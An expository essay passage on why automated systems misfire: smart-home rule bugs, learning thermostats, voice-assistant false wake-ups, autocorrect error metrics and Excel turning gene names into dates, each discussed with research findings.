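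Many systems let users add a state to a rule with the word WHILE. Keeping a window closed during rain then takes two rules, one for when rain starts while the window is open and another for when the window opens while it is raining. Users can easily write only the first.

A rule that requires two events to happen at the same moment hardly ever runs. In *Supporting mental model accuracy in trigger-action programming* (Huang and Cakmak, 2015), someone who wants an email whenever they get to work on time writes a rule to send one if they arrive at work and it is 9am. If they arrive at 8:55, they get no email, because the rule runs only if they arrive at exactly 9:00.

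In *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (2019), Brackenbury, Deora and colleagues sorted mistakes in rules into ten classes, covering control flow, timing and users' wrong expectations of the system. They showed 153 people a series of ready-made rules, half of them with bugs, and asked them to predict what each rule would do. Bugs in most of the classes made the rules harder to predict. Proofreading is therefore a weak safeguard, because people are more likely to misread faulty rules.

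Real rules have gaps too. Nandi and Ernst (2016) ran a checking tool on 96 rules that users had written for openHAB, an open-source home automation system, and found that 80% had too few triggers to work correctly. This result was based on each rule's actions, without input from the owners, some of whom may have been content with their rules as they were.

Commercial products did little to catch such mistakes. In January 2019, Palekar and colleagues checked eight services, including Amazon Alexa, Google Home and IFTTT, for nine classes of error. Only Stringify and SmartRules deliberately blocked any of them, and both blocked only rules that joined two events or two states. Five of the other six didn't let users combine triggers. All eight let a user write a rule to turn on a light at 6pm without adding one to turn it off.

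### Repairing rules in a simulated house

A faulty rule would matter less if its owner could easily fix it after seeing it go wrong. *Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 30 people, who spent a total of 84 hours repairing rules in a 3-D simulated house with 162 devices. In each of five tasks, participants went through a daily routine in the house, saw a problem, then tried to correct the rules. In one task, a blind opened when it was dark outside, and in another, the entrance gate sometimes stayed open all night.

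Ten of them worked without help, using an ordinary rule editor. Five of the ten completely solved the easiest task, which only required changing the time a light came on. No more than two solved any of the other four tasks, and in three of those four, most answers were completely wrong.

In 21 of this group's 50 sessions, people misunderstood how the parts of a rule worked, and all 21 sessions failed. Several thought that "IF brightness goes below level 3" applied for as long as the room was dim, but it applied only at the moment the reading dropped below 3. Others treated WHILE as another IF. They added "WHILE the clock is 10pm" to a rule, expecting the rule to run an extra time at 10pm, but this restricted the rule to that moment, so it almost never ran. The distinction is easy to confuse, and even the researchers swap the two terms in one description of their tutorial. If the tutorial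 contained the same mistake, it may have caused some of the confusion, though they describe the lesson correctly elsewhere.

People also expected one rule to cancel another. To keep the blind shut at night, some added a rule to close it at 10pm, but the original rule could still open it later. Programming experience sometimes made things worse. Seven people, six of whom had programmed before, gave up on a garage door task because they wanted a loop that would keep checking a sensor, and the editor had no loops. A single rule to close the door when the infrared sensor stops detecting something would have been enough.

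The other 20 participants had software that proposed repairs. Ten of them marked a timeline to show when a device had acted wrongly or failed to act. For the other ten, the software looked for overrides, such as someone closing a blind within a minute of its opening automatically. It then searched for changes to the rules that would have avoided at least 30% of the errors, and ranked them by a score:

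score = missing actions supplied + wrong actions prevented − other actions lost − 0.25 × other actions added

Suppose a repair would turn on a light at five moments, but the user asked for only one of them. The repair gains 1 point for that moment and loses 0.25 for each of the other four, so it scores zero. The software therefore favours adding an action if the user asked for it on more than one occasion in five. The researchers chose this low threshold because people in their pilot studies often forgot to mark moments when they would have liked the action. The threshold is sensible for a light, but the formula uses the same weights for a garage door, which is a much bigger problem if it opens four times when nobody asked.

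Both kinds of help made confusion less damaging. When people misunderstood a rule's parts, they still repaired the rule correctly in 14 of 23 sessions with the timeline and 12 of 20 with overrides. People could often pick out a good rule they could not have written. But in 10 of the 100 assisted sessions, they rejected every correct proposal. One woman turned down a rule that would have kept the blind shut, because she thought its extra WHILE would make the blind open more often.

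Overrides didn't help when the owner slept through the mistake, because an owner who doesn't know the gate is open won't close it. In the ten sessions on the gate task, the software that relied on overrides never proposed a correct repair. The timeline did better on that task, but people using it took about 11 minutes per task on average, compared with 6 for the override version. All the participants were repairing somebody else's rules in a house they didn't live in. Owners may do better with rules they wrote themselves, at least while they remember why they wrote them.

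### Stating what must always be true

Lefan Zhang, who led the debugging study, had earlier developed AutoTap with colleagues, a tool meant to spare people most of the rule-writing. Users state a property that the home must satisfy, such as that "it is raining" and "the window is open" should never occur together, and the software writes the rules.

AutoTap first maps the situations the devices can be in. With rain and one window, there are four: dry or raining, with the window open or closed. Only rain with an open window breaks the property. This happens when rain begins while the window is open or when someone opens the window while it is raining. AutoTap writes a rule for each case. No device can stop the rain, so both rules close the window. They apply only to those two changes, so people can still open the window whenever it is dry.

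The map grows with more devices, but the procedure stays the same. The software finds every step from an allowed situation to a forbidden one, then adds or changes a rule so that the home leaves the forbidden situation immediately. It can also repair an owner's existing rules this way.

The researchers asked 71 owners of smart devices for ten things that should always or never be true in their homes, to find out what people would want to state. Nearly all the answers fitted one of seven patterns. One person wrote, "My smart window should never be opened while the AC is on."

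In a second study, 78 people each tried to express seven wishes out of a set of 14, using either rules or properties. For each of the 14 wishes, a larger share of people succeeded with properties than with rules, and the difference was statistically significant for five. Most of those five needed several rules to cover every case. In one, a robot vacuum cleaner kept getting stuck on the drawstring of an open curtain. One property solves this, but the same fix takes two rules, one for the vacuum starting while the curtain is open and one for the curtain opening while the vacuum is running. Fewer than 5% of people wrote both rules, while more than 55% stated a correct property.

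These results probably make AutoTap look better than it is, because the researchers based the wishes on the first study, where they had asked people for properties. When one rule was enough, people did about equally well with either method.

The software produced working rules from 157 of the 158 correct sets of properties that participants wrote. Most failures came from what people asked for. In the vacuum task, a common mistake was to choose "always" instead of "never", which required an open curtain and a running vacuum to always occur together. Opening the curtain would then have started the vacuum. In another task, participants had to delay the cleaning when guests were over, and most forgot to have it start again afterwards.

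### A thermostat that learned from a visit

Most smart device owners may never write a rule. In *When Smart Devices Are Stupid*, He, Martinez and colleagues surveyed 72 owners in July 2018 and found that 82% had never written one. The most common reason was having no programming experience. Some were afraid of breaking something.

A thermostat that learns its own schedule avoids that difficulty. The first Nest, released in October 2011, recorded the changes people made to the temperature and built a schedule from them in about a week. If its motion sensor detected nobody for about two hours, a feature called Auto-Away switched to an energy-saving temperature. Yang and Newman (2013), in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, interviewed 23 people in 19 American households that had installed one. Ten of the households also kept diaries for three weeks.

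One man was happy with his Nest thermostat in February 2012, but by August he was thinking of removing it. His pregnant daughter had come to stay, and the family turned the temperature down because she disliked hot weather. The Nest then treated this as a daily preference. "It makes assumptions, and I don't like the assumptions," he said. The thermostat had registered the change correctly, but turning the dial doesn't show whether someone wants the house cooler for one evening or permanently.

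Nine participants, many of whom kept regular hours, said the Nest remembered their settings well enough. Eight said the learning did not work well. Some changed their behaviour to suit it. One man played with the temperature constantly in his first week and found the resulting schedule "all over the map". He erased it and started again, making no more than three changes a day. Later he deleted some temporary changes the Nest had learned, and it stopped learning altogether, which he decided was probably his own fault.

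The Nest thermostat learned fastest in its first few days and was slow to change its schedule after that. This may be why some owners thought it adapted too quickly, while one called it "arrogant" for not keeping to the temperature he had set.

The thermostat's Auto-Away feature sometimes turned on while people were home and sometimes failed to turn on when they left. A man working at home noticed that the house had warmed to about 80°F and switched the feature off. He still walked past the thermostat every hour for the next six hours to make sure it detected him. A week later, he found that the air conditioning had been running all day in an empty house, but he left Auto-Away off because he no longer trusted it. In four of the ten households that kept diaries, the feature wasted energy by failing to turn on while people were out.

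A motion sensor can't distinguish an empty house from one where someone is sitting still in another room. If the house is empty four times out of five after two hours without movement, switching to the energy-saving temperature is worthwhile only when making someone at home uncomfortable is less than four times as bad as cooling an empty house. A person who works from home may care more about comfort, and their house will also be empty less often. Thermostats can now also use the location of residents' phones, which helps, but not when the only person home is a visiting grandparent whose phone the system doesn't track.

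Learning from adjustments also made the Nest favour comfort over saving energy. Most participants had expected it to save energy, but people generally adjust a thermostat because they are too hot or too cold. One man found that his house stayed warm for longer than it would have under his own settings. The Nest had based its schedule on the preference for warmth revealed by his adjustments, without taking into account his stated preference for saving energy.

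Yang and Newman suggest letting people flag temporary changes. The thermostat would learn from all other changes, so users would have nothing extra to do on ordinary days. They doubt that more sensors would solve the problem, because some events are too rare to form a pattern. But they acknowledge that flagging may fail too, because people may not realise at the time that they are making an exception. The man with the visiting daughter would have had to think about the thermostat's schedule while he was trying to make her comfortable.

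### Whose house is it?

A wall thermostat usually can't tell who has just adjusted it. One respondent in the survey by He and colleagues wanted to be able to pay the electricity bill, but had a husband who liked "to keep the house like a fridge". The respondent was constantly changing what their Nest had learned.

Suppose one spouse sets the air conditioning to 66°F and the other sets it to 76°F. A thermostat that treats them as one person might average the settings to 71°F, which neither wants, or copy the most frequent setting, which favors whoever adjusts it more often. An override also no longer shows that the thermostat's action was wrong, because one spouse may be reversing exactly what the other wanted.

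One father in the Nest study dealt with this by setting the schedule by hand. He did not want the thermostat to learn from his family, because he thought they chose needlessly high or low temperatures and often forgot to change them before going out. He may have been right, but the researchers interviewed no one else in his household. In 15 of the 19 households, they spoke only to the person in charge of the thermostat, and in 18 of the 19 that person was a man.

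Rules can also exclude other members of the household. Zaidi, Karanika and colleagues (2026), in *Control in Context*, interviewed a man who said his wife couldn't change any routine he added in the app for his Tapo devices. A routine that suits him may keep doing the wrong thing for her because she can't correct it.

He and colleagues propose that devices detect conflicting preferences and guide the family towards a fair settlement. They also suggest that devices detect when a guest has left, perhaps from a drop in the number of phones connected to the home, and then discard the guest's preferences. That might well have prevented the trouble after the daughter's visit. It wouldn't help the couple, because even knowing exactly what each of them wants doesn't settle who should get their way.

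### Laughing speakers and a wave of the hand

Voice assistants can respond to commands that nobody gave, even though a spoken command should be much clearer than the turn of a dial. In March 2018, owners of Amazon's Echo speakers reported that Alexa, the company's voice assistant, was laughing for no apparent reason. Amazon said the speakers sometimes misheard other speech as "Alexa, laugh". It replaced that phrase with "Alexa, can you laugh?", which is longer, so other speech is less likely to be mistaken for it. It also had Alexa say "Sure, I can laugh" before laughing, so that anyone in the room would know why.

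People seldom ask a smart speaker to laugh, so even if it is very accurate, most of its laughs could be mistakes. Suppose it hears 1,000 sentences a day and mistakes one in 100,000 for the command to laugh. It will laugh unprompted three or four times a year. If its owner asks for a laugh once a year, most of its laughs will be mistakes.

Speakers can also wake up when nobody has said the wake word. In 2020, researchers at Northeastern University and Imperial College London reported playing 134 hours of television programmes to several popular models, which activated by accident as often as 0.95 times an hour, or 1.43 times for every 10,000 words. At that rate, three hours of television a day would wake the speaker about three times. A maker can require a closer match to the wake word, but the speaker will then miss more genuine requests. Google began letting owners adjust this sensitivity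 in 2020, which in effect lets them set the action threshold. Someone who lives alone and rarely watches television can reasonably choose a lower threshold than a noisy family.

Gestures can be riskier. Nest also made a smoke alarm, the Nest Protect, which people could silence with a wave of the hand. In April 2014, the company announced that it had found in laboratory tests that someone might activate this feature unintentionally, which could delay the alarm in a real fire. Nest stopped sales and disabled the feature through a software update, then resumed sales that June without the feature.

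The action threshold explains why Nest gave up on the gesture instead of refining it. A correctly recognised wave only saves someone from reaching for a button. If silencing the alarm in a real fire is 100,000 times as bad as that convenience is good, the alarm should respond only when the probability that the person wants silence and is safe is above 99.999%. A motion sensor is unlikely to provide that much certainty, because people near a fire may well be waving their arms.

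A false alarm from a security camera does less harm at first. Owners surveyed by He and colleagues complained of cameras that reacted to pets or went off "every time the wind blew". But after many false alarms, an owner may ignore an alert about a real burglar.

### Going back to the switch

When automation fails, people often go back to something simpler. Zaidi and colleagues surveyed 43 people who each owned at least four smart devices, and interviewed eight of them. Of those surveyed, 65% had experienced a device not working as intended, and 23% reported misheard voice commands. Many of the problems were faults, such as lost Wi-Fi, but someone whose hallway light doesn't come on can't always tell a fault from a misfire.

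Owners who normally controlled everything through one app or voice assistant tended to check there first. If that didn't help, they opened the manufacturer's own app or went to the device itself. Half of those surveyed had restarted a device to fix it. One man said he would "just switch it off and back on again" after other things had failed.

Some of these retreats became permanent. One person, who had to relearn how to set up a routine every time, now relied on them only in the room where the family's animals lived. Another checked the app to make sure the heating had come on "rather than just trust it." A third gave up on a voice-controlled television that kept getting commands wrong, and eventually replaced it. The sample was small and made up of fairly committed owners, so less enthusiastic people may give up sooner. The interviews also took place before Amazon and Google rebuilt their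 home assistants on language models.

Zaidi and colleagues recommend making it easy to move between central and manual control, and warn against hiding the manual options in pursuit of a perfectly seamless home. Their advice makes sense because people can easily reverse a wrong action when a switch is within reach. But if someone turns off a smart bulb at an ordinary wall switch, the bulb loses power, and the rule that should turn it on the next evening will fail. The home's records will show that the bulb went offline, but not why.

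### What a rule leaves unsaid

Software can reject a rule that joins two events, because such a rule makes little sense whoever wrote it. Palekar and colleagues also describe a mistake that no check of the logic could find. Someone writes a rule to turn off the porch light at 11pm, comes home later than that, and finds the porch dark. They wanted the light to go off only if they were already at home. The rule is clear, and many people would want what it does. It is wrong here only because its author had a condition in mind and did not write it down.

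The researchers suggest comparing new rules with those of many other users. If most people who turn off a porch light at a fixed time add a condition about being at home, the software could suggest that condition to others. Like the prior that keyboards use, this would help people who forgot the condition but bother those who left it out on purpose. In a later survey of 447 people, many did not mind rule patterns that security tools flag as errors, so checking rules for bugs also involves guessing what the owner wants.

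A smart home can still do the wrong thing when its owner specifies properties, or statements of what should be true of the home. AutoTap's developers asked owners for statements that held "at all times, with only occasional exceptions, if any", but AutoTap enforces them without exceptions. People leave room for exceptions when they say "always" or "never", but rarely list them because another person would understand. For example, someone who says that the window should never be open in the rain means it, but will still want it open to let out smoke from burning toast.

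## Why do frequent small failures go uncounted and unfixed?

Someone clearing smoke from the kitchen notices at once when an automated window shuts, but most misfires are easier to miss. For example, a keyboard changes a word in a text message, the sender doesn't reread it, the recipient works out what the sender meant, and the keyboard's maker never learns of the error. Even misfires that are counted may go unfixed. Researchers have found one kind of Excel misfire in thousands of published papers, and Microsoft took years to offer a way to turn it off.

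### Measuring mistakes without seeing the text

Counting a keyboard's mistakes requires knowing what each user meant to type. Google's Gboard logs when a user enters or edits a word, along with timings and scores, but to protect privacy it doesn't log the word itself. Sivek and Riley therefore used the words modified ratio, the share of words that users change after entering them, as a proxy for the error rate. They acknowledge that it leaves out errors that users miss or decide not to fix, and that it includes changes of mind. Someone who types "nice" and then decides on "lovely" raises the ratio even though the keyboard did nothing wrong.

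As a formula,

ratio = e × f + m

where e is the share of words that are wrong when the user enters them, f is the share of those that the user later fixes, and m is the share of words that the user changes for other reasons. The engineers would like to know e, but they can see only the total.

Suppose Google releases a version of autocorrect that turns more typos into real words that fit the sentence. People would then catch fewer of the mistakes, because a wrong word that makes sense is harder to notice than a typo such as "tjis".

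| Per 1,000 words | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong words | 80 | 90 |
| Share of wrong words that users fix | 75% | 50% |
| Wrong words fixed | 60 | 45 |
| Words changed for other reasons | 5 | 5 |
| Words modified ratio | 6.5% | 5.0% |
| Wrong words left in messages | 20 | 45 |

The ratio falls by nearly a quarter, although the new version makes more mistakes and leaves more than twice as many in people's messages. Typing speed, another of the engineers' main measures, would probably improve too, because people would spend less time on fixes. Conversely, when Apple began underlining corrected words, people presumably caught more of the bad corrections, which would raise a ratio like this one even if the keyboard made no more mistakes than before.

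Gboard's engineers reduce one of these problems by testing new versions on randomly chosen users. People in both groups change their minds about equally often, so those changes barely affect the comparison. But random assignment doesn't help with unnoticed errors if the new version makes them harder to see. More data doesn't help either. The smallest group in Sivek and Riley's experiments typed 90 million words, enough to detect a very small change in the ratio, but even a thousand times as many words wouldn't have revealed how many errors people missed. The number could be large, since participants in Alharbi's earlier typing study left about a third of wrong corrections in place.

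That study used a copying task, so it could count the errors its participants missed. The researcher supplies a phrase and the participant types it, and any difference between the two is an error, whether or not the participant noticed. The method is also easy to use with many people. Sivek and Riley mention one study that collected copied text from more than 37,000 volunteers on their own phones.

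Copying phrases is an unusual way to use a phone. The phrases usually come from a standard set, and researchers often remove the punctuation and tell people to type quickly and accurately. People copying these phrases don't need to enter their own surname, switch to Spanish halfway through or swear, which are the things keyboards handle worst.

Researchers have tried to study typing in more ordinary conditions. One team had people copy text at various points in their normal day and found that they typed differently than in the laboratory. Another built a keyboard that recorded 30 volunteers' real typing for three weeks, with frequent redactions for privacy. It collected nearly a million keystrokes, but Sivek and Riley point out that the sample of volunteers was small and unrepresentative. In *A glimpse of mobile text entry errors* (2018), Komninos, Dunlop and colleagues wrote that "very little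 is actually known" about how typing errors arise in real life and how people deal with them.

### Gene names that turn into dates

Spreadsheets are a rare case where outsiders can count misfires in real work. Geneticists refer to genes by short symbols, which for many years included SEPT2 and MARCH1. When someone types these into Microsoft Excel with its default settings, Excel converts them to 2-Sep and 1-Mar because they look like dates. Treating such text as a date is sensible for people who keep budgets and timetables, but wrong for a geneticist. A list of genes shouldn't contain dates, so a researcher who finds 2-Sep in one can be confident that it is an error without asking the author.

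In *Mistaken Identifiers*, Zeeberg, Riss and colleagues (2004) reported that some gene names kept coming back as "unknown" when they tested two of their programs for processing genetic data. They traced this to Excel, which had changed at least 30 gene names into dates, including DEC1, a possible target for cancer treatment. Excel had also read some laboratory codes as numbers in scientific notation, so 2310009E13 became 2.31E+13. The errors had reached a carefully maintained public database.

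Excel kept no copy of the original input, so nobody could recover a gene's name from the converted cell alone. MARCH1 and MARC1 are different genes, for example, but both become 1-Mar. Zeeberg and colleagues described ways to prevent the conversion, such as putting an apostrophe in front of each name, but warned that all of them required the user's continued attention. They hoped Microsoft would stop making the conversion the default.

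Twelve years later, *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* (Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta, 2016) measured how common the errors had become. The researchers downloaded the spreadsheets published alongside papers in 18 journals. If at least five of the first 20 cells in a column contained gene symbols, their software treated the column as a gene list and searched it for dates and converted numbers. They then opened every suspect file to check. Of the 3,597 papers with gene lists, 704 had errors. In 166 of the 987 affected files, a reader could not work out the missing gene from anything else in the file, such as an accession number. Some errors were in the first few lines, which suggested to Ziemann and colleagues that nobody had properly reviewed those files before publication.

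The result received a lot of attention, and members of the same team expected errors to become less common. But when Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021) repeated the exercise in *Gene name errors*, they found a much higher error rate.

| | 2016 scan | 2021 scan |
|---|---|---|
| Papers published in | 2005–2015 | 2014–2020 |
| Where they came from | 18 journals | Open-access genomics papers from many journals |
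| Papers with Excel gene lists | 3,597 | 11,117 |
| Papers with errors | 704 (19.6%) | 3,436 (30.9%) |
| Could detect dates stored as five-digit numbers | No | Yes |

The 20% and 31% rates are not directly comparable, because the second scan covered many more journals and its software detected a kind of error that the first had missed. This error occurs when someone notices that SEPT2 has become a date and changes the cell's format to text. Excel stores a date as the number of days since the start of 1900, so the cell then shows a number, such as 42615 for 2 September 2016, instead of the gene. In a sample of affected files, about 16% contained errors of this kind. Leaving them out would lower the 2021 rate to roughly 26%, so they account for less than half of the gap. The different journals and years probably account for the rest.

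The yearly figures within the 2021 scan are a better guide to the trend, since Abeysooriya and colleagues used the same software throughout. The rate was 30.1% for papers published in 2014 and 31.4% for those published in 2020, and stayed between 28% and 33% throughout. Publicity in 2016 evidently made little difference. In The Conversation article *Excel autocorrect errors still plague genetic research, raising concerns over scientific rigour*, the researchers said that the problem was "actually getting worse". The number of affected papers did rise, from 282 to 698 a year, because more papers included gene lists.

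The second scan also found some unexpected conversions. In a few papers, AGO2 had become 2 August, probably because the authors' software was set to a language such as Spanish or Italian, in which August is "agosto". In another paper, the protein name "jun-1" had become 31 May. Abeysooriya and colleagues suspect that the spreadsheet treated it as June minus one.

### Renaming the genes, then changing Excel

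The HGNC, the committee that standardises human gene names, first tried to tell people how to change their Excel settings. It gave up because it could not reach everyone who used Excel for gene lists, according to its *Summer newsletter 2020* (2020). It then consulted researchers who worked on the affected genes, with mixed results at first, and changed the symbols during 2019. SEPT1 became SEPTIN1, and MARCH1 became MARCHF1. When the committee published its new guidelines in August 2020, one person wrote, "I almost thought it's a joke".

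Elspeth Bruford, who coordinated the committee, told The Verge that about 27 genes had new names. When asked why scientists had made the change instead of Microsoft, she said that gene lists were "quite a limited use case" and that Microsoft had little incentive to change features so many other people used.

Other spreadsheet makers had shown that converting gene names to dates was a choice. In Ziemann and colleagues' tests, Google Sheets left the names alone, while LibreOffice, a free alternative to Excel, converted them. By the time of the 2021 tests, Google Sheets was converting the names and LibreOffice had stopped.

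Microsoft eventually announced settings for turning off several of Excel's automatic conversions in July 2022, initially for people who test early versions (Fifadra, 2022, *Control data conversions in Excel*). Fifadra, a product manager, acknowledged that customers had complained about the conversions for years. Microsoft made the settings generally available in October 2023 (Fifadra, 2023, *Control data conversions in Excel for Windows and Mac*).

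The settings solve only part of the problem, because Excel still converts by default. A scientist who doesn't know that SEPT2 will become a date has no reason to look for them. Microsoft's *Set automatic data conversions* also warns that Excel may still treat text with a space or hyphen, such as "JAN-1", as a date, so the protein name "jun-1" may be converted too.

Scientists also share files. If four people in turn open and save a plain-text gene list, and each has an 80% chance of having turned the conversion off, the chance that all four have done so is 41%. Once one of them has saved the file with gene names converted to dates, the others can't restore the names by changing their own settings.

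Some users who replied to Microsoft's announcement said the settings did not work at all. One had imported damaged phone numbers into a customer database before anyone spotted the problem. Several complaints were about long numbers appearing in scientific notation, not about dates, and people for whom the settings worked had little reason to comment. The replies therefore don't show how often the settings fail.

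Nobody seems to have published a new count since the settings became generally available. The closest is *Gene Updater* (Koh, Ooi and colleagues, 2022), which examined files that 11 journals had published in June 2022. Of the 81 files with gene symbols, 28 (35%) contained date errors. The genes had been renamed by then, but older data still used the old names. The sample was small, and 18 of the 28 files with errors came from a single journal. The study also counted files instead of papers, so its figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones. A 2026 guide for geneticists, *Ten common mistakes that could ruin your enrichment analysis*, still cites the 2016 scan.

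Opinions differ on how much harm the errors do. Only about 30 of roughly 44,000 human genes are vulnerable, so losing them will rarely overturn a paper's conclusions. But the losses are concentrated in a few families, such as the septins, which help cells divide and include the genes formerly named SEPT1 and SEPT2. Someone who reuses a damaged list to study cell division may find most of the septins missing. Researchers who use the list for other purposes may never notice.

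### The typos that iPhone users blamed on themselves

An error is harder to recognise when it has an innocent explanation. In 2025 and early 2026, many iPhone owners thought their typing had got worse. Some had run into the iOS 26 fault that dropped letters, and because the keys appeared to respond, they blamed themselves. BGR quotes one user who had been blaming the typos on "Getting Old", and the article's writer had thought the same about their own. A commenter on Michael Tsai's blog post *iOS 18 and iOS 26 Autocorrect* (2025) had put theirs down to "my fat fingers" on a small phone.

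Users who blame themselves for typos that a fault caused are making a reasonable mistake. If someone normally mistypes 5% of letters and the fault spoils another 1%, five out of six typos are their own, and they can't easily tell which ones the fault caused.

In the autumn of 2025, a slow-motion video of a typist pressing "U" and getting another letter spread widely. BGR and others took it as proof of a keyboard fault, partly because auto-correction was off. The video's creator wrote in a forum thread started by Mity, *Is there a keyboard bug in iOS26*, that he had noticed more errors since iOS 16 but had "always assumed it was due to my own clumsy typing".

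But MacRumors later corrected its report to say that the user had been using QuickPath, Apple's swipe-typing feature, and that the video showed the feature working as intended. If so, people mistook a misfire for a fault. Even with auto-correction off, swipe typing can still guess wrong about what the user wants.

MacRumors doesn't explain how swipe typing produced the result. Nick Heer had pointed out in Pixel Envy's *iOS Keyboard Bugs* that no English word contains "thj", the letters that appeared when the typist began "thumbs". Someone quoted on Tsai's blog suggested that the phone might highlight the key where a finger lands but enter the one where it lifts. That would fit a fast tap that slides a little, which could also look like a short swipe. Others blamed lag or bad words in the phone's dictionary. Heer and Tsai could not reproduce the problem, but another writer said he had reproduced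 it immediately.

Apple did fix one fault, the missing letters, in iOS 26.4 in March 2026. Its release notes listed the change in one line about better keyboard accuracy, among enhancements that also included new emoji. For other problems, such as some albums not playing at their release time, the notes say that an update "fixes an issue". Someone who had blamed their own typing for months would not have learned from the keyboard line that the phone had been losing their letters.

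The keyboard may also have treated the errors as words users meant to type. PhoneArena's *iOS 26.4 patches the recent iPhone keyboard bug* reports that it had added many of the resulting misspellings to its personal dictionary and would keep using them after the update. The article recommends resetting the dictionary, which also deletes any names and slang the keyboard has learned. Apple's notes don't mention the dictionary problem, but it is plausible because the iPhone's dictionary could learn repeated typos in the past.

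It is also hard to tell whether the reset helps. PhoneArena's writer noticed an immediate improvement, but had also installed the update. Tsai saw no improvement after updating, and doesn't say whether he reset his dictionary. One of his readers noticed that "the" kept losing its last letter, but wouldn't type the misspelling even as an example, for fear of teaching it to the phone.

### Why people keep using something that fails

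People may tolerate autocorrect's mistakes because it does more good than harm. Alharbi and Stuerzlinger tested this in *Auto-Cucumber* (2022) with 20 students, who each copied 30 phrases on their own phones. Five had no autocorrection, and five had a version that always put in the right word. The other ten had versions set to get about 10% or 20% of corrections wrong by putting in a similar word. The students rated their frustration and effort before they started and after every five phrases.

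Typing without autocorrection was the most demanding, mentally and physically. Students with perfect corrections were the least frustrated, and those with no corrections or a 20% failure rate were the most frustrated. Autocorrection with a 20% failure rate still generally did better than none, and most students said they accepted that it would sometimes be wrong.

This is weaker evidence of a net benefit than it seems. The software changed a word only when the student had miscopied it, so the study left out the mistake people complain about most, which is spoiling a correctly typed word. When the software failed, it replaced one wrong word with another, and the student would have had to fix the first one anyway.

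The results are also less certain than the statistics imply, because the analysis treats 140 ratings, seven from each student, as if they came from 140 different people. With only five students in each group, one unusually cheerful or irritable person could have noticeably changed the results.

The interviews show that people who leave autocorrect on may still be unhappy with it. Before the study, 90% of the students had it switched on, and 60% rated their phone's predictive features as good or very good. But most didn't know how to turn it off, and many wanted a button on the keyboard for this. One student who noticed a wrong correction wondered whether their own typing was to blame, saying "maybe it is just me."

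### Five seconds at a time

Each mistake also wastes little time, about 5.5 seconds for a wrong correction in the study by Alharbi and colleagues. The following sum is only an illustration, because it uses invented numbers of users and mistakes.

| Illustrative sum | Value |
|---|---|
| Users | 100 million |
| Wrong corrections that each user fixes per day | 1 |
| Time to fix each one | 5.5 seconds |
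| Time lost per user per year | 33 minutes |
| Time lost by all users per year | 56 million hours |
| The same in full-time jobs, at 1,800 hours a year | 31,000 |

Nobody can do much with an extra five seconds a day, and the corrections that are right may well save each user more time than that, so the total time lost is not a measure of suffering.

The total is more useful for deciding what an engineer should work on. Preventing just 1% of these wrong corrections would save as much time each year as 310 people spend at work, so even a large team could justify spending a year on it.

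Users, by contrast, have little reason to report a problem. Suppose a report takes five minutes, and a fix would halve the number of wrong corrections and save the user about 17 minutes a year. If one report in a thousand leads to such a fix, the user can expect to save only about one second a year by reporting. Almost everyone will sensibly not bother, so the company would be wrong to assume that users who don't report problems are satisfied.

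It can also be hard to report the problem in a way that helps. BGR's only advice to people with keyboard trouble was to use Apple's feedback site and wait. One of Tsai's readers, whose phone kept changing their name to that of San Francisco's train system, wanted to hold a finger on the suggestion and tell the phone never to make it again. This would take a second and be much clearer than an ordinary undo.

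### Slowing down and working around

People also change their behaviour to avoid errors, which can take more time than fixing them. *Aversion to Typing Errors* describes research showing that people type more slowly when mistakes have worse consequences. In *The Limits of Expert Text Entry Speed*, Banovic, Sethapakdi and colleagues (2019) used a mathematical model of skilled typists to show that their dislike of errors limits their speed, which makes highly accurate autocorrection less useful. A typist who trusted the software could type faster and let it correct more of the mistakes.

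Suppose someone types 1,000 words a day at 40 words a minute, which takes 25 minutes. If they slow down to 36 words a minute because they don't trust the keyboard, they spend nearly three minutes more. Fixing ten wrong corrections would take less than one minute. These speeds are invented, but they show how caution can take more time than fixing the errors it prevents. Caution also makes the keyboard look better, because someone who types carefully has fewer words to fix afterwards, which lowers the words modified ratio.

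Checking takes time too. The students in the frustration study spent longer reading over their phrases when they had no autocorrection or when it failed 20% of the time. Some said they checked emails to an employer or messages to their parents more than once. One had sent a family group a message after autocorrect changed "dear" to "dead".

Workarounds reduce the pressure for a proper fix, because the people who understand a problem best are often the first to find a way around it. A geneticist who knows that Excel turns SEPT2 into a date will import the column as text, or sort it afterwards to bring any dates to the top. Since their own files are fine, they have less reason to complain, while colleagues who have never heard of the problem go on publishing dates in place of gene names. Renaming the human genes was a much better workaround because it protects people who don't know about the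 problem, but it doesn't correct old files or help with many other species. Abeysooriya and colleagues found 1,544 vulnerable gene names across 104 groups of organisms.

### When the harm falls on a few

An average can hide a problem that is serious for a small number of people. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 users change 5% of their words, while one, whose surname the keyboard keeps replacing, changes 20%. The overall ratio is 5.015%. Fixing that person's problem completely would lower it by only 0.3% in relative terms, about the size of the smallest improvement that Gboard's engineers reported for their new language model. If the fix made things even slightly worse for everyone else, the ratio would rise, and anyone judging by it would leave the fix out.

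Bruford's explanation for Microsoft's inaction fits this pattern, and the history of the gene names counts against some of the other explanations. The errors had been measured by 2016, and by its own account Microsoft had heard from annoyed customers for years. Self-blame can't explain the delay either, because Zeeberg and colleagues had identified Excel as the cause in 2004. The remaining explanation is that the feature helped most users and harmed a few, and Microsoft bore almost none of the harm.

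The iPhone fault could affect anyone who typed quickly, and nobody benefited from losing letters. Apple released a fix about five months after the video spread, though it hasn't said what prompted the work. Geneticists waited 19 years for a switch in Excel that everyone could use, and it arrived as one of four. The other three stop Excel from removing zeros at the start of a number, cutting off the end of a long number, or reading a code with an "E" in it as scientific notation. Those conversions can damage phone numbers, card numbers and product codes, so the geneticists may have got their switch because a much larger group of customers was also annoyed.

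## Does asking people work better than watching them?

Many misfires don't show up in what people do, so a company may need to ask people what they want instead. But questions interrupt people, and most people ignore the questions, so asking is worthwhile only if people can tell the company something its records don't already show.

There are reasons to doubt that people can predict what they will like, a position that *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) calls the crowd view. Statistical rules match or beat expert judgement in many fields, and models given only a person's Facebook likes judged their personality more accurately than friends and spouses did. In a 2009 experiment, people predicted how much they would enjoy an event more accurately from a stranger's reaction than from information about the event, though they expected the opposite. Recommenders apply the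 same principle, using the reactions of millions of strangers.

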